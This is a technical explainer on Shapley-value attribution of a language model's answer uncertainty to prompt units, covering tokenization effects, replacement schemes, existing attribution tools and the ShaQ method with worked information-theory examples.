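With $n$ units there are $2^n$ coalitions, so small units require a lot of computation. "Who is the president of this country?" has 128 coalitions if each of its seven words is a unit, but only 8 if the units are "Who is", "the president" and "of this country". A page of 400 words in 20 sentences has about a million coalitions of sentences and more than $10^{120}$ coalitions of words.

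Tokens can be smaller than words, and a fragment of a word often means nothing by itself. Shilpika and colleagues scored the importance of each prompt token for several small language models. One prompt used the labels "Passage" and "Question". The models split "Passage" into two tokens, which scored lower than the single token "Question". For one Llama model, the fragment "age" had a negative score because the model's response would have been more probable with "entence" in its place. When the researchers made that replacement, the nonsense word "Passentence" produced the same, more coherent response as "Sentence". A user who saw "age" highlighted would be unlikely to guess that replacement.

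Splitting a word into tokens also changes the Shapley values. Suppose two words lower the entropy by 1 bit, but only when both are present. If words are the units, each gets credit for half a bit. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits one of the words in two, and the entropy falls only when all three tokens are present, each token gets a third of a bit. The split word then gets two thirds of a bit in total, and the whole word gets one third. Two models with different tokenizers could therefore give different shares for the same prompt even if they behaved identically.

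Using whole sentences as units takes less computation than using phrases, but it can hide the effects of individual phrases. A high share for a sentence shows the user where to look, but not which phrase to revise. If one phrase in the sentence raises the entropy by 1 bit and another lowers it by 1 bit, the sentence may get a share of zero.

Phrases are usually the best units for a user who wants to reword a question, because a phrase is about the smallest piece one can sensibly rewrite. But there is no standard way to divide text into phrases. Lee and colleagues use only phrases with several plausible readings and make each as short as it can be while remaining coherent. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a grammatical parser to divide sentences into phrases up to a maximum length, then merges some of the short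 ones. Its method, MExGen, also lets users exclude text such as punctuation and system prompts. Excluded text stays in every coalition, so any uncertainty it causes is part of the starting point and isn't attributed to any unit.

Long inputs need units of more than one size. MExGen scores sentences first, then divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. This works well when the scores measure importance to an answer, but if they measure effects on entropy, it could miss a sentence whose phrases have large but opposite effects, because the sentence would score near zero and never be divided.

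### Ways to make a unit absent

There are five main ways to make a phrase absent, and each changes what the phrase's share of the uncertainty means. The table shows each one applied to "this country" in the question about the president.

| Method | What the model reads | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The question without the phrase | How the spread of answers would differ if the user had not written the phrase |
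| Masking | A filler token in place of the phrase | The effect of the phrase compared with a position that has no content |
| Sampling | Other phrases, drawn from some distribution | The effect of the phrase compared with others that might have stood there |
| Summing out | Every possible token in turn, weighted by the model's own probabilities | The same as sampling, without sampling error |
| Leaving it unclarified | The phrase itself, under each of its readings | How much of the spread would vanish if the user fixed the meaning |

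The simplest way to handle a missing unit is to delete it from the text, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) likewise define a piece of text as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Their pieces can be sentences, words or tokens.

Masking replaces missing tokens with a filler, so the number of tokens stays the same. The usual filler is the padding token, which is normally used to bring texts of different lengths to the same length. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses it, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses it for the words of the question. The padding token may not be neutral, because it may rarely appear in the middle of a sentence in a model's training data.

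The result of sampling replacements depends on where they come from. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as one possible reference for text. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a share computed with one would measure the model's sensitivity to wording.

### Deleting a phrase and clarifying it

Deleting a phrase and clarifying it can lead to different conclusions about whether it adds uncertainty. In the earlier example, "this country" could mean France or Peru, and the pooled answers had 1.5 bits of entropy. Learning the country removed 1 bit on average. Suppose the entropy of the answers to the question as the user wrote it (the raw-prompt entropy) is also 1.5 bits.

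Deleting "of this country" leaves "Who is the president?". The model might then name the heads of various countries, companies and universities. If it is equally likely to give any of eight names, the entropy is 3 bits. The phrase therefore lowers the entropy by 1.5 bits, and if positive shares mark sources of uncertainty, its share is −1.5. Clarification gives the same phrase a share of +1, because 1 bit would vanish if the user named the country. Both shares are correct, because the phrase makes the question much narrower but still leaves two countries open.

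A different model might assume that a question with no country is about the United States and always give the same name. The entropy after deletion would then be zero, and the phrase's share would be +1.5. The sign of the share under deletion depends on what the model assumes when the phrase is missing, which has little to do with whether the phrase is vague.

A user who sees a score of −1.5 will probably leave the phrase alone, although naming the country would help. One who sees +1.5 might delete the phrase and get a confident answer about the wrong country. Clarification is the better guide here because it matches a change the user can usefully make.

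Deletion is better for finding out whether a piece of text, such as a paragraph of background, makes a model more certain of its answers. In "Who is the president of France?", deleting "of France" would raise the entropy from 0 bits to 3 for the first of these models, so the phrase has a share of −3. Its clarification share is zero because there is nothing to clarify. Clarification shares based on mutual information are never negative, as Lee and colleagues prove for their method, so they cannot identify text that increases certainty.

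### Prompts with holes

Deleting or masking words produces text unlike most of what the model was trained on. For example, deleting a word can leave "Who is the president of?", and the share of uncertainty attributed to that word then includes the effect of the broken grammar. Shilpika and colleagues note that many implementations therefore replace tokens instead of deleting them.

The problem is worse for entropy than for the probability of an answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method by asking where Beyoncé was born and supplying a short text that says she was born and raised in Houston. When they remove the sentence that mentions Houston, the model replies that the answer is not in the context. Attributing the original answer handles this correctly, because the new reply is very different from the original (the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.01). But if the model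 gave the same new reply in all ten samples, the entropy would be zero. The sentence about Houston would then get no credit for reducing uncertainty, even though the model could not answer without it.

A broken prompt can also raise the entropy if the model guesses at what the user meant, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Larger units reduce the problem somewhat, since a text usually still reads normally with a whole sentence missing. Clarification avoids the problem because it keeps every word of the prompt and only makes the user's meaning more specific, but the added clarifications must still fit together.

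### Ambiguity from a missing word

Lee and colleagues use the question "Who won the world cup?" as an example of ambiguity that comes from missing information, since it names neither a sport nor a year. No token is responsible for the missing year, but an attribution restricted to the existing words must still divide the total among them. Some of the uncertainty about the year may go to "won" and some to "world cup", and a user who tries to reword either may not think of adding a date. Assigning the date to "is" in the earlier question about the president has the same weakness.

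One can add an empty unit where the year would go. Under deletion, the null player axiom gives this unit a share of zero, because removing an empty string leaves every coalition unchanged. Under clarification, the unit can take several values, such as 2018 and 2022, and it gets a share like any other phrase. Lee and colleagues do this with an empty tag. A person or a model still has to detect that the year is missing.

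### Marginal and conditional replacement

When several units are absent, their replacements can either ignore the units that remain or respect them. Marginal replacement draws them from a fixed distribution whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Conditional replacement draws only what is plausible given the rest. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives a certain answer to prompt $x$, and let $x'$ be a prompt drawn from the fixed distribution. With $\bar{A}$ for the absent units, the two averages are

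$$p_{\text{marg}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_A, x'_{\bar{A}})\big], \qquad p_{\text{cond}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_A = x_A\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, and the words of a sentence almost never are.

Take the prompt "I am in Lima, Peru. Who is the president?" and suppose that users write only "Lima, Peru" or "Paris, France", equally often, and that the model ignores the city. As before, the entropy is 1.5 bits when both words are missing and 1 bit when both are present.

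With marginal replacement, "Lima" alone doesn't determine the country, so the entropy stays at 1.5 bits. Adding "Lima" doesn't change the entropy whether it comes before or after "Peru", so its share is zero and "Peru" gets the full −0.5 bits. With conditional replacement, "Lima" implies "Peru", so either word alone lowers the entropy to 1 bit and adding the other doesn't change it. Each word's share is therefore −0.25 bits.

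The argument for marginal replacement is that "Lima" doesn't affect the model's output, so giving that word a share misdescribes the model. The argument for conditional replacement is that nobody writes "Lima, France", and a model's output on such a prompt is poor evidence of its uncertainty on real ones. A conditional share also reflects what a reader could infer from each word. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither choice is right in general, and that it depends on whether the user wants shares that are true to the model or true to the data. Someone debugging a model will usually want marginal shares. Conditional shares are more useful to someone deciding which facts to ask a patient for, since there is no need to ask for a fact that the other answers already imply.

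Conditional replacement is harder to compute because it needs a separate distribution for every coalition. With text, a language model can supply these distributions by filling in the missing words. If that model is also the one under study, gaps in its knowledge affect both the replacements and the answers.

The same choice arises with clarifications. Lee and colleagues generate the readings of each phrase separately, which they compare to marginal replacement. They suggest filtering out contradictory combinations of readings as future work.

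Ordinary Shapley tools average the model's output over the replacements. If that output is an entropy, they divide the averaged entropy that Watson and colleagues use among the parts of the input. Using the local conditional entropy instead requires averaging the answer probabilities before computing the entropy, as in the formulas above.

### Attribution tools for language models

Several tools apply Shapley values to prompts, but they attribute the answer, not its uncertainty. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates the importance of tokens or longer strings to a response from randomly sampled coalitions. To attribute entropy, such a tool would have to collect several responses for each coalition, group them by meaning, and use the entropy of the groups as the coalition's value.

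TextGenSHAP, a method by Enouen and colleagues, treats each unit of text as a voter that helps to elect an answer. It starts with documents, then moves to the sentences of the important documents, and then to the words of the important sentences. Two details would have to change for it to attribute uncertainty. Its experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each masked prompt has exactly one answer and an entropy computed from those answers would be zero for every coalition. The method also ignores decreases in an answer's probability. An entropy version would need to count both increases and decreases, or the shares would not add up to the total.

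MExGen is easier to adapt in principle, because it separates the value being attributed from the rest of the method. A component called a scalarizer turns each response into a number, such as its similarity to the original response. When the model's probabilities are available, the number can instead be the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. Entropy could replace the scalarizer, but it is computed from many responses, so taking ten samples per prompt would mean generating ten times as much text. Of MExGen's three ways to compute scores, only L-SHAP approximates the Shapley value.

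Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the choice of scalarizer matters a good deal. They explained the same news summaries with log-probabilities and with five measures that compare texts. The rank correlations between the log-probability scores and the others were only 0.43 to 0.58 (1 means identical rankings), even though all six were meant to measure how important the text was to the same answer. A ranking by importance to the answer is therefore unlikely to be a safe substitute for a ranking by uncertainty.

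Their tests also give some support to using grammatical units. MExGen identified important text better than PartitionSHAP, which divides the input into runs of tokens, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units, since the two tools also compute their scores differently.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids prompts with holes by using a substitute for the language model. Its units are the tokens of a source document that the model used to answer a question. Each token is stored with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, the method looks up the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the text before that token. It uses these entries to predict the next token, giving closer matches more weight. A coalition has the value 1 if its entries give the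 most weight to the token that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. An absent token is left out of the store.

This design lets Xiao and colleagues compute exact Shapley values in time quadratic in the number of tokens. To attribute entropy, one would replace the 0 or 1 with the entropy of the votes over all possible next tokens. The fast algorithm would then no longer apply, because it counts the coalitions in which adding one token flips the vote. The result would also describe the voting procedure's uncertainty, which could differ from the language model's.

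The probabilistic attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues, from May 2026, comes closest to dealing with uncertainty, although it is not a Shapley value. It compares the probability of a response $s$ given the whole prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

$$A_k = \log \frac{p(s \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus k})\, p(s \mid x_{k \to w})}$$

Here $x_{\setminus k}$ is the prompt without token $k$, and $x_{k \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in its place. The sum runs over the model's vocabulary. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to weight each replacement. It multiplies the probability of $w$ after the preceding tokens by the probability of the rest of the prompt after $w$, then scales the products so that they sum to 1. This method, called conditional replacement, leaves no gap in the prompt. It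 requires the model's token probabilities, and it is slow because the vocabulary is large.

A word can get very different scores for the answer and for the entropy, even with the same replacements. Suppose the question is "Who is the president of Peru?" and only "France" and "Peru" could fill the last position, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The model gives one name for France and two equally likely names for Peru, and it answers with one of the latter. That name has a probability of 0.5 given the full question and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ with the country unknown, so the score of "Peru" for the answer is $\log_2 (0.5/0.1) = \log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. The entropy is 0.92 bits with the country unknown and 1 bit with "Peru", so the word raises the uncertainty by only 0.08 bits.

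Turning this score into a Shapley attribution of entropy would require the probabilities of all the likely responses, not just one, and summing over the possible values of several missing tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two missing tokens have ten billion combinations, so one would have to estimate the sum by sampling.

Shilpika and colleagues measure what they call replacement entropy. They replace a token with each of the most likely alternatives that together cover 90% of the probability, then compute the entropy of the responses. With greedy decoding, each version of the prompt has a single response, so all of the entropy comes from changing the token. If all the alternatives count equally, the entropy therefore equals the mutual information between the response and the token. Tokens with strongly positive or negative scores tended to have high replacement entropy.

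Replacement entropy is therefore closely related to clarification, but it varies one token while the others stay fixed, as leave-one-out attribution does, and it counts two wordings of the same answer as different responses. Its alternatives are other words the user might have written, such as "customs" or "security" for "police" in one of the prompts. A user who meant "police" learns how sensitive the response is to that word, but not whether the word was unclear.

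## Attributing uncertainty to ambiguous phrases, step by step

Lee and colleagues' method, ShaQ (Shapley-based input uncertainty quantification), estimates how much of a model's uncertainty would disappear if the user clarified each ambiguous phrase. It builds on Hou and colleagues' input clarification ensembling, which gives one score for the whole prompt.

### Input clarification ensembling

Hou and colleagues have a language model write several clarifications of the prompt. For the question about the president, one clarification could be that "this country" means the US. They add each clarification to the prompt separately and collect several answers to each version. A different model can answer the prompts. To clarify ambiguous questions, they tried GPT-4 and a small Llama model that they had trained on questions paired with clarifications.

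They then pool the answers from all the versions. With $q(C \mid x)$ for the distribution that the clarifications come from, the pooled probability of an answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(C \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The entropy of this distribution is the mixture entropy. It equals the mutual information between answer and clarification, which comes from disagreement between the versions, plus the average entropy within each version. The mixture entropy can differ from the raw-prompt entropy, because a model given the question without a clarification may answer according to only one reading.

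One of the paper's examples is a school math problem. On vacation, John spends 6 hours boating, half that time swimming and 6 hours watching shows. The next sentence is "This was 30% of the time he spent". Sightseeing took 40% of his time, and the model must work out how many hours that was. If "this" means only the shows, the total is 20 hours and the answer is 8. If it means all three activities, which took 15 hours, the total is 50 hours and the answer is 20.

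For problems like this one, the clarifications were five paraphrases, since rewording a sentence can settle what "this" refers to. Suppose the model always answers 20 to three of the paraphrases and always answers 8 to the other two. The mixture entropy is then 0.97 bits, and all of it is mutual information because the answers to each paraphrase have no entropy. If four of the five paraphrases had led to 20, the figure would be 0.72 bits. The result depends on how often the clarifying model produces each reading, which may not match how often users intend it.

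A bad clarification can leave the question without an answer. Hou and colleagues search the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and label those answers "Unknown". If every answer to a clarification is "Unknown", they discard the clarification. Otherwise they treat the refusals as a sign of missing knowledge and divide their probability equally among the other distinct answers. For example, if the model gives one name three times, gives another once and refuses once, the two names get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But if it gives one name three times and refuses twice, that name gets a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero even though two of the five answers were refusals. ShaQ handles refusals the same way.

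Input clarification ensembling can already locate uncertainty roughly. A prompt often consists of an instruction and a question, and one can clarify just one of them at a time and compare the two scores. Each score measures what a component contributes when it is clarified first. As with leave-one-out attribution, the scores need not add up to the total.

### The parallel with ensembles of models

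The calculation copies the Bayesian one, which varies the model's parameters instead of the prompt. Researchers often approximate the Bayesian calculation with an ensemble, which is several versions of a model trained from different random starting points. For $M$ versions with parameters $w_1, \dots, w_M$, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the mutual information as the mixture entropy minus the average entropy of the members:

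$$I(Y; W \mid x) \approx H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j} p(y \mid x, w_j)\Big) - \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j} H\big(p(y \mid x, w_j)\big)$$

Replacing each set of parameters with a clarification gives the formula of Hou and colleagues. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out both versions, and the two terms exchange labels:

| | Ensemble of models | Ensemble of clarifications |
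|---|---|---|
| What varies | The parameters | The clarification |
| What stays fixed | The prompt | The parameters |
| Mutual information | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Average remaining entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic, as an estimate |

The labels are justified by what happens in ideal cases. If training succeeds, every member of the ensemble learns the true distribution of answers, so the members agree, the mutual information is zero, and any remaining entropy comes from the question. If a prompt is already clear, clarifications don't change the answers, so the mutual information is again zero, and any remaining entropy comes from the model.

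The second half of the argument holds only if the clarifications remove all the ambiguity. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, warns that generated clarifications may not. For example, telling the model that "this country" means Peru doesn't specify the date, and if the model is then uncertain between two presidents, the calculation counts that uncertainty as missing knowledge.

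*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to the word "aleatoric" here. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, yet the purpose of finding it in a prompt is to reduce it by asking the user what they meant. This is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't change the calculation. Lee and colleagues keep "aleatoric" and also use a more neutral term, "input-induced uncertainty".

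Varying the prompt is more practical than training several large models, because anyone can add a sentence to a prompt and most researchers can't afford the training.

### ShaQ's definitions

Lee and colleagues call their units ambiguous spans. Each is the smallest coherent, unbroken piece of the prompt that has more than one plausible interpretation. Spans cannot overlap. In the earlier sentence about the bank, the two spans are "the man in the suit", who may be a customer or a robber, and "the bank".

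Each phrase $k$ has a variable $C_k$ whose values are its possible readings. For a coalition $A$ of phrases, $C_A$ stands for the readings of all of them together. The value of the coalition is the mutual information between the answer and those readings:

$$v(A) = I(Y; C_A \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\big[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\big]$$

$v(A)$ is the average drop in entropy, in bits, when somebody clarifies the phrases in $A$ and leaves the others ambiguous. It is 0 when $A$ is empty, and when $A$ contains all the phrases it equals $I(Y; C \mid x)$, the mutual information that Hou and colleagues compute for the whole prompt.

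Before ShaQ, *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) used game theory to divide the mutual information between several variables and a target. It gave shares to combinations of variables as well as to single ones. ShaQ gives shares only to single phrases, which are easier to show to a user.

The Shapley value needs the amount that phrase $k$ adds to each coalition. Subtracting $v(A)$ from $v(A \cup \{k\})$ cancels the mixture entropy, which appears in both, and leaves

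$$v(A \cup \{k\}) - v(A) = \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\big[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c_{A \cup \{k\}}}\big[H(Y \mid x, c_{A \cup \{k\}})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the definition of the conditional mutual information $I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$. This is the further fall in entropy from clarifying phrase $k$ when the phrases in $A$ are already clear. The share of phrase $k$ is therefore

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$$

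Leave-one-out attribution keeps only the term of this sum in which $A$ contains all the other phrases, and gives it a weight of 1.

Efficiency follows from adding up the contributions along any one order of clarification. Every intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ survives. The Shapley values average over all orders, and each order has the same sum, so

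$$\sum_k \phi_k = I(Y; C \mid x)$$

Lee and colleagues conclude that ShaQ generalizes input clarification ensembling. The algebra supports this if both methods use the same clarifications. In practice, Hou and colleagues clarify the question as a whole, while ShaQ clarifies it phrase by phrase, so the two methods can give different totals for the same question.

Each phrase's share is also limited, because learning which reading is meant cannot provide more information about the answer than the entropy of the readings. For $m$ equally likely readings, that entropy is $\log_2 m$ bits. Lee and colleagues generate up to three readings per phrase, so no phrase can score above 1.58 bits. "This country" therefore has the same limit as a name that three people share, even though it could refer to nearly two hundred places.

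### From a question to a grid of answers

ShaQ uses language models in four roles, each with its own instructions. The roles are the Localizer, the Generator, the Answerer and the Clusterer. One model can fill all four, as GPT-4 did in the main experiments on questions.

The Localizer copies the question exactly and puts numbered tags around the ambiguous phrases. Its instructions define a phrase as ambiguous if knowledgeable people would give different factual answers because of it. They list four usual causes: a name that several well-known things share, such as "the flash", which could mean the 1990 or the 2014 television series; a role that several people have held; a missing detail, such as the sport in "Who won the world cup?"; and an answer that has changed over time. The Localizer should add no tags to a question that almost everybody would answer the same way.

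When a detail is missing, the Localizer inserts an empty tag where the detail would naturally go, and the Generator supplies readings for that tag.

The Generator receives the question, one phrase and the reason that phrase is ambiguous. It writes up to three short statements, each of which fixes one reading. The statements must exclude one another and lead to different answers. The Generator is instructed to write too few statements rather than include implausible ones, and to write only one if one reading dominates. A phrase with a single reading can't change the answer, so its share is exactly zero. The Generator can therefore still reject a phrase that the Localizer marked by mistake.

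Earlier work mostly left open what makes a clarification valid. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions in *What Is a Clarification?* and illustrate them with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?". First, a clarification must pick out one answer. "In the 1967 film" gives Sterling Holloway, and "in the 2016 film" gives Scarlett Johansson. Second, the answer must also be a valid answer to the original question, so a clarification can't change the snake to Mowgli. Third, clarifications that lead to the same answer count as one.

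That last condition matters because ShaQ gives every reading on the list equal weight. Two readings with different answers give a score of 1 bit. If the Generator writes one of them twice in different words, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3 and the score falls to 0.92 bits. Equal weighting also makes a reading intended by one user in twenty count as much as one intended by nearly everybody, as long as the Generator lists the rarer reading as plausible.

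Tang and colleagues also distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can act on. A model that knows only the 2016 film might name Johansson under both clarifications. ShaQ would then give the phrase a share of zero, although the question is still ambiguous. To find which readings a model can handle, they reverse ShaQ's order. They first ask the model for all plausible answers, then have it write a clarification for each one and answer the clarified question several times. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again.

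The Answerer gets the question and one reading for every ambiguous phrase. Lee and colleagues use the example "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", which has two ambiguous phrases. With two readings each, there are four combinations, and the Answerer responds to each several times (five in the experiments), using at most five words per answer. Its instructions are to follow the given reading even if another answer is more famous, because if it kept giving the famous answer, no phrase would appear to contribute to the uncertainty.

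The Clusterer then groups the answers from all the combinations in one pass. It puts "22 episodes" and "22" in the same group but separates "New York Yankees" from "New York Mets". This step is unnecessary if the possible answers are a short fixed list, such as three labels.

Clustering the answers separately for each combination could make the comparison invalid. Suppose a question has two readings, and under either one the model writes "1998" half the time and "1 October 1998" the other half. Clustering all the answers together might merge the two dates, giving 0 bits of uncertainty, while clustering them separately for each reading might keep the dates apart, giving 1 bit for each reading. Clarifying the question would then appear to add a bit of uncertainty only because the answers were grouped differently.

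### Bottom-up marginalization

We now have a grid with one cell for each combination of readings, each holding probabilities for the answers. Computing the Shapley value also requires entropies for coalitions in which some phrases have no fixed reading. ShaQ computes these from the grid without querying the model again. Lee and colleagues call this procedure bottom-up marginalization. For each coalition $A$, it works as follows.

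1. Choose one reading for each phrase in $A$.
2. Find all the cells that contain those readings and average their answer probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of that average.
4. Do the same for every other choice of readings for the phrases in $A$, and average the entropies.

If each phrase has $m$ readings and $\bar{A}$ stands for the phrases outside $A$, step 2 is

$$p(y \mid x, c_A) = \frac{1}{m^{|\bar{A}|}} \sum_{c_{\bar{A}}} p(y \mid x, c_A, c_{\bar{A}})$$

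For the empty coalition, the average runs over the whole grid and gives the mixture entropy. Subtracting the result of step 4 from the mixture entropy gives $v(A)$. (In describing this stage, the paper also writes $v(A)$ for the result of step 4 itself. Anyone who put that number into the Shapley formula would get every share with the wrong sign.)

### A worked example with two phrases

Suppose a user asks, "Is the museum open on the holiday?" The prompt includes the opening hours of a science museum and an art museum, and "the holiday" could be Labor Day or Christmas Day. The science museum is open on Labor Day but closed on Christmas Day, and the art museum is closed on both. The model always reads the hours correctly, so it answers "yes" for the science museum on Labor Day and "no" for the other three combinations.

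With nothing clarified, the probability of "yes" is 1/4, and the mixture entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 + \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

The table shows the entropy for every coalition and every reading.

| Phrases clarified | Reading | Probability of "yes" | Entropy | Average entropy | Value $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
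| "the museum" | Science museum | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| | Art museum | 0 | 0 | | |
| "the holiday" | Labor Day | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| | Christmas Day | 0 | 0 | | |
| Both | Science museum, Labor Day | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.811 |
| | Each of the other three combinations | 0 | 0 | | |

Whichever phrase comes first lowers the average entropy from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so it contributes 0.311 bits. The phrase that comes second removes the remaining 0.5. Each phrase is first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley share is the average of 0.311 and 0.5, or 0.406 bits. The two shares add up to 0.811 bits, up to rounding.

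Leave-one-out attribution gives each phrase $0.811 - 0.311 = 0.5$ bits. These scores add up to 1.0, which is 0.189 more than the 0.811 bits being attributed. Clarifying each phrase on its own gives each one 0.311 bits, for a sum of 0.623, which is too small by the same 0.189 bits.

These numbers are familiar in information theory, because the question behaves like an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Information Decomposition*, analyse the gate and call the 0.189 bits synergy, meaning information that the inputs provide only in combination. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gets the same figure by the same subtraction, on the grounds that independent inputs carry no information about each other and so can't duplicate each other's information about the output. The Shapley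 value gives each phrase its own 0.311 bits plus half of the synergy.

Synergy can account for all of the uncertainty. Consider the question "Is my colleague in the same city as my client?", where each person is equally likely to be in Paris or Lima. Learning where only one of them is leaves the answer as uncertain as before, but learning where both are removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Clarifying one phrase at a time would therefore attribute 0 bits to each phrase, and leave-one-out attribution would give each phrase 1 bit, for a total of 2. Shapley values split the 1 bit equally, giving each phrase half a bit.

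The three methods agree when there is no synergy. Bohm and colleagues give the example of two switches that select one of four lights, one by row and the other by column. Each switch provides 1 bit of information about the light, whether or not the other is known. An ambiguous question works the same way if every combination of readings has a different answer.

In the museum question, a user who clarifies just one phrase gains 0.311 bits on average, while leaving only one phrase unclarified gives up 0.5 bits. The Shapley share of 0.406 bits therefore doesn't match the gain from any single action. The Shapley value is the right choice for dividing the total, for example in a display that shades each phrase by its share. The values of the single-phrase coalitions are more direct for deciding which phrase to clarify next, but they are all zero in a question like the one about the two cities.

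### Why no contribution is negative

No phrase can have a negative share in ShaQ because entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. In the museum question, the probability of "yes" is 1/2 for the science museum and 0 for the art museum. The averaged distribution gives "yes" a probability of 1/4 and has an entropy of 0.811 bits, while the average of the two entropies is 0.5 bits. The gap is the average KL divergence of the separate distributions from their mean, and KL divergence is never negative.

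The proof takes a coalition $A$ and a phrase $k$ outside it. Bottom-up marginalization computes the answer distribution with $k$ open by averaging over the cells of the grid. One can do this in two stages, first over the other open phrases and then over the readings of $k$. So the distribution with $k$ open is the plain average of the distributions for its $m$ readings:

$$p(y \mid x, c_A) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{c_k} p(y \mid x, c_A, c_k)$$

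By concavity, the entropy on the left is at least the average of the entropies on the right:

$$H(Y \mid x, c_A) \ge \frac{1}{m} \sum_{c_k} H(Y \mid x, c_A, c_k)$$

This inequality holds for every choice of readings in $A$, so it still holds after averaging over them. The left side becomes the average entropy before clarifying $k$, and the right side the average entropy after. Their difference is what $k$ adds to the coalition, so $k$ never adds a negative amount. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of these amounts with positive weights, so it can't be negative either.

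The guarantee covers only averages. A single reading can still raise the entropy, as "science museum" does here, from 0.811 bits to 1.

The first step of the proof fails if one queries the model separately on each partly clarified prompt. Suppose the model interprets the original museum question as being about the art museum and always answers "no", so the entropy with nothing clarified is 0 bits. Specifying the museum raises the average entropy to 0.5 bits, so "the museum" gets credit for −0.5 bits. Lee and colleagues attribute such negative values to inconsistent estimation and designed the bottom-up procedure to prevent them. The drawback is that ShaQ divides the mixture entropy, which does not reflect that this model always answers "no" to the original question.

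The pooled entropy and the average of the separate entropies must also give each clarification the same weight. Azizi, who uses the whole-prompt version of the decomposition, notes that the concavity of entropy guarantees a non-negative result when every clarification has the same number of answers. Suppose one clarification has 5 answers, 3 of them "yes", and another has 10, with 7 "yes". Pooling all 15 gives a probability of 2/3 and an entropy of 0.918 bits. The separate entropies are 0.971 and 0.881, which average 0.926 when weighted equally, so the mutual information is slightly negative. ShaQ could have the same problem if it discarded a combination that the model couldn't answer and did not adjust the weights of the rest.

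ShaQ's grid pairs every reading of one phrase with every reading of the others, so the readings of different phrases are independent. For independent readings, $I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$ equals the information that the answer and $C_A$ together carry about $C_k$. Adding phrases to $A$ never reduces that information. So, on average, a phrase never contributes less because others are already clear, and its leave-one-out score is never smaller than its Shapley share.

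This rules out the overlap between the robber and the bank that Lee and colleagues use to motivate the method. The grid still gives a robber who walks into a riverbank the same weight as every other combination. In ShaQ's results, leave-one-out attribution can err only by exceeding the total, as it does for the museum.

### Statements in medical dialogue

Many ambiguous sentences are statements, so the Answerer has no question to answer. For example, a patient who describes phlegm as "pretty dark" may mean that it is thick and discoloured or that it has blood in it. Lee and colleagues adapted ShaQ to such statements and applied it to staged interviews between doctors and patients, using GPT-4.1.

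The main change is to the Answerer, which rewrites the statement in at most 20 words to include one reading. Its instructions include the example "It hurt a little every time I exercised." If "exercised" means strenuous weightlifting, the Answerer writes that it hurt during heavy weightlifting, and if it means light stretching or walking, the Answerer writes that instead. The Clusterer then groups the rewritten sentences by clinical meaning, and the method builds the grid and computes the entropies and Shapley values as before.

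The Localizer receives the conversation only up to the current sentence, as a tool running during a real consultation would. Its instructions are stricter than the ones for questions. It marks a phrase only if two common readings conflict and the choice between them would change the clinical picture. It doesn't mark ordinary symptoms such as "headache" or phrases that are merely vague.

Rewriting changes what the entropy measures. In the museum question, a phrase scores highly if its reading changes the answer. In the medical version, the Answerer is told to write the reading into its output, so a different reading almost automatically produces a different output. If the Answerer always does this and the Clusterer separates the results, every combination of readings has its own cluster. Each phrase with two readings then gets exactly 1 bit, and each phrase with three gets 1.58 bits, regardless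 of the other phrases.

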